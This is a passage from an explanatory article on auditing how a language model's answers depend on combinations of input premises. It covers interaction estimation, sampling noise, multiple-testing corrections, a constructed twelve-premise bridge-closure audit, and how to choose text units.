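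SPEX makes the weaker assumption that few interactions are large, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail when many are. The number of large interactions also affects how much computation is needed. For an earlier method based on Möbius coefficients, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives an amount of computation proportional to nK log n, where K is the number of important interactions. If K grew as fast as the number of masks, the method would no longer save computation.

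This assumption is hard to check when there are many units, which is when testers need it most. Qin and colleagues could show that a few percent of the interactions reproduce a model's outputs because they ran every mask, which is possible only with few units. With 100 units, a tester can only check how well the surrogate predicts the model's outputs on new random masks. The learned order that Wan and Wang used in M3-Test relies on a different assumption, that a new model will fail on the same combinations as earlier ones.

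### Sampling noise

If a model's answers vary from run to run, the tester has to average several runs per mask. Suppose a single run has a standard deviation of s and the tester can afford R runs in total. A leave-one-out effect is the difference between two masks, each with R/2 runs. A pairwise interaction combines four masks, each with R/4 runs. Independent errors add up whether the formula adds or subtracts the outputs, so

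variance of a leave-one-out effect = 2 × s² / (R/2) = 4s²/R

variance of an interaction = 4 × s² / (R/4) = 16s²/R

Estimating an interaction takes four times as many runs as estimating a leave-one-out effect with the same precision. If the model answers "closed" about half the time, estimating a leave-one-out effect to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 runs, and estimating an interaction that precisely takes about 1,540.

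The ratio is only two when both estimates come from the same four-mask experiment, because the leave-one-out effect then uses half the runs.

Smaller interactions need even more runs. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which raises the required sample size from four times that needed for the main effect to 16 times. A study large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. The interactions it did detect would look more than three times their true size on average, because only overestimates would be large enough to be statistically significant.

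Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives a similar calculation for experiments on people. If a two-group study needs 100 people to detect an effect, and a second factor reduces that effect by 70%, a four-group study needs 800 people to detect the reduction. The same arithmetic applies to two premises that partly replace each other.

Stronger redundancy takes fewer runs to detect. In the constructed log-odds example of the police notice and the radio bulletin, each leave-one-out effect is 1 and the interaction is −6. Because the interaction is six times as large in magnitude, detecting it takes 4/36, or a ninth, as many runs as detecting either leave-one-out effect.

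Data Colada also points out the common mistake of inferring an interaction because one effect is statistically significant and another is not. Suppose deleting the notice has a significant effect when the bulletin is missing but not when it is present. The effects could still be equal, with one estimate just above the threshold and the other just below, so the tester has to test the difference between the two effects.

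For higher-order interactions, the noise in the estimate depends on the measure. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) studied a direct estimate of the Shapley interaction index from m random masks. They prove that for groups of k units, with k at least 2, its variance is at most proportional to n^(k−1)/m, where n is the total number of units. With 100 units and a fixed number of masks, this limit is 100 times higher for triples than for pairs.

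Their own method, ProxySHAP, fits a surrogate made of decision trees, as ProxySPEX does, and calculates the trees' interactions exactly. It can then use the direct estimate to correct for what the trees missed. This correction removes bias but adds variance, so they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 units. With more units, the correction needs far more than n^(k−1) masks, which in their experiments meant more than 10,000 runs. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, but at least 32 of these were tabular, so the comparison is only partly about language.

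More runs on one question also don't show how the model handles other questions. Krishnamachari describes a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and treats them as a million independent observations. An auditor who tests 1,000 masks on one question makes the same mistake if they report the results as 1,000 observations of the model's reasoning in general. Krishnamachari also advises running the conditions in random order. If the auditor runs all the intact inputs on Monday and all the reduced ones on Friday, a change to the model in between could look like an effect of the missing premises.

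### Testing thousands of pairs

With 100 units there are 4,950 pairs. If none of them interact, testing each pair at the usual 5% significance level will produce about 250 false positives. Even with 12 premises there are 66 pairs, which will produce about three.

The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Krishnamachari describes, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 4,950 tests, the level drops from 0.05 to about 0.00001, so an estimate has to be 4.4 standard errors from zero, instead of 2, to be significant. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given interaction, the tester needs about 3.5 times as many runs per pair.

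The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/4,950, and reports every pair up to that point. For the 40th pair, the threshold is about 0.0004. The procedure is meant to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the reported pairs. Krishnamachari recommends it when researchers run many tests and report the significant ones.

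The estimates in the all-pairs design also share runs, so an error in one run can affect many of them. Every interaction formula includes the output for the intact input. If that output is too low by chance, all 4,950 estimated interactions shift downwards, and the whole input looks more redundant than it is.

Estimating each pair's interaction takes one run with the intact input, two with single removals and one with a double removal. Only the double removal is unique to the pair, so repeating the other runs improves every estimate. Running the intact input and the 100 single removals ten times each instead of once adds 909 runs to the original 5,051, an increase of 18%. It reduces the variance of every interaction estimate by about two thirds, from 4s² to 1.3s², where s² is the variance of a single run.

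After the search, the tester should measure the selected pairs again. The largest of 4,950 estimates is probably too high, partly because the tester picked it for being large. Fresh runs avoid this bias, and with only five pairs left to test, the Bonferroni threshold rises to 1%.

### A constructed audit of twelve premises

Suppose a model must say whether the bridge is closed to lorries and has twelve premises. Five of them matter. The log-odds of "closed" start at −4 and change as follows:

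- They rise by 5 if the police notice, the radio bulletin or both are intact. This is the duplicated fact.
- They rise by 2 if the wind rule and the wind reading are both intact. This is the conjunction.
- They rise by 1 if the queue report is intact.

The other seven premises, such as the age of the bridge, have no effect. The tester knows none of this. Each run returns the log-odds plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows the results without the noise.

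| Stage | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full and empty inputs | 20 + 4 = 24 | 4 and −4 |
| Leave-one-out | 12 × 4 = 48 | Wind rule 2, wind reading 2, queue report 1, the rest 0 |
| Additivity check | 0 | Gap of 3 |
| Group removals | 10 × 4 = 40 | Removing nine premises together causes a drop of 5 |
| Random masks | 250 | Two pairs interact |
| 2×2 confirmation | 2 × 4 × 10 = 80 | Interactions of −5 and 2 |
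| Total | 442 | |

The log-odds are 8 higher with all the premises than with none. The tester runs the full input 20 times because every leave-one-out score depends on it.

In the leave-one-out test, nine premises score about 0, including the police notice and the radio bulletin. A tester who stopped here would report that the model relied on the wind and the queue.

In the additivity check, the scores add up to 5, which leaves a gap of 3. The standard error of the gap is about 0.6, so noise is unlikely to explain it. The gap understates the redundancy because the conjunction partly cancels it.

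In the group-removal stage, the tester removes all nine low-scoring premises at once, and the log-odds fall from 4 to −1. At least two of the nine must therefore be able to replace each other. The tester then restores each premise alone, leaving the other eight out. Restoring either the notice or the bulletin brings the log-odds back to 4, while restoring any of the other seven changes nothing. This stage is worth running even when the gap is zero.

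The tester draws 250 random masks, keeping each premise with a probability of 1/2, and fits a surrogate to 200 of them, with a term for every premise and every pair. Twelve premises need only 79 terms, including the baseline, so SPEX is unnecessary. Kang and colleagues also consider it feasible to list every term when there are few units and the interactions are of low order. Each estimated interaction has a standard error of about 0.07. After correcting for 66 pairs, the tester can reliably report interactions larger than about 0.25, and two pairs qualify: the notice with the bulletin, and the rule with the reading. The tester then checks the surrogate's predictions on the other 50 masks. The errors are only slightly larger than the noise, so large interactions among three or more premises are unlikely.

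In the 2×2 confirmation, the tester runs all four combinations for each of the two pairs ten times, with the other ten premises intact. For the notice and the bulletin, the interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 + (−1) = −5. For the rule and the reading, it is 4 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. The standard error is about 0.13.

The whole audit takes about a tenth as many runs as testing each of the 4,096 masks once. The all-pairs design would find these two pairs in fewer runs, since running its 79 masks four times each takes 316. But it would miss a fact that appeared three times, which the group removal would detect.

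The audit could still miss a failure that requires a particular combination of eight premises to be present or absent. Such a failure occurs on one mask in 256, and 250 random masks have a 38% chance of never including it. A failure that occurs on only one of all the possible masks would escape the audit more than 90% of the time. Even if a failure appears once in the sample, the tester may dismiss it as noise, so rerunning any mask where the surrogate's prediction is far off would help.

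The group stage could also detect a dependence without identifying its source. Suppose the nine low-scoring premises contained two separate conjunctions, each enough for the answer. Removing all nine would lower the log-odds, but restoring any one premise would not raise them again. The tester would then have to restore the premises in pairs, of which there are 36.

The audit is practical largely because the tester can see log-odds. A tester who saw only sampled answers would have to detect the effect of deleting the wind rule as a drop in "closed" answers from 98% to 88%. An 80% chance of detecting that drop takes about 94 runs per mask instead of four, so the full input and the twelve single removals alone would take more than 1,200 runs. Access to the model's probabilities can save more runs than a better design.

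### Choosing the units

Removing larger units of text reduces the number of combinations. A text of 100 sentences has about 10³⁰ masks, but if it has ten paragraphs and the tester removes only whole paragraphs, there are 1,024.

A tester who removes whole paragraphs can't see how the sentences within each one combine. If the police notice and the radio bulletin are in the same paragraph, removing that paragraph changes the answer, and the tester learns that the paragraph matters but not that it states the fact twice. That is enough for some audits, and leave-one-out detects a dependence it would have missed if the tester had removed single sentences. Opposite effects within a paragraph can also cancel, as in group screening.

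If 100 sentences are grouped into ten paragraphs of ten and each paragraph is perturbed as a unit, the test can't isolate interactions between sentences in the same paragraph. This affects 450 of the 4,950 sentence pairs, or about 9%. These pairs may include more than their share of the interactions, because neighbouring sentences often explain or refer to each other.

A tester can start with whole paragraphs and then split the ones that matter into sentences. Testing all pairs of ten paragraphs takes 56 runs. If two of the paragraphs interact, testing all pairs of their 20 sentences, with the other paragraphs intact, takes another 211. That makes 267 runs, compared with 5,051 for testing all pairs of the 100 sentences. This approach fails if the first stage discards a paragraph that matters only in combination with two or more others.

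Another option is to group the sentences at random and repeat the test with a new grouping. Any given pair of sentences has a one in 11 chance of landing in the same group of ten, so the chance that both groupings hide the pair is below 1%. However, removing scattered sentences leaves more broken references than removing a whole paragraph.

Two studies from 2026 argue that a small number of units is often enough. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* reports that fewer than ten important text segments can often capture a model's inference patterns, and that calculating all the interactions for one input takes 30 to 50 seconds on average. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* also recommends a small set of meaningful units. The aim of both studies was to describe the overall distribution of interactions, for which a selection of units may be enough.

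An auditor who needs to know whether one particular fact affects the answer can exclude fewer units from the combination tests. The selection method also matters, because choosing the units with the highest leave-one-out scores would exclude both copies of a duplicated fact.
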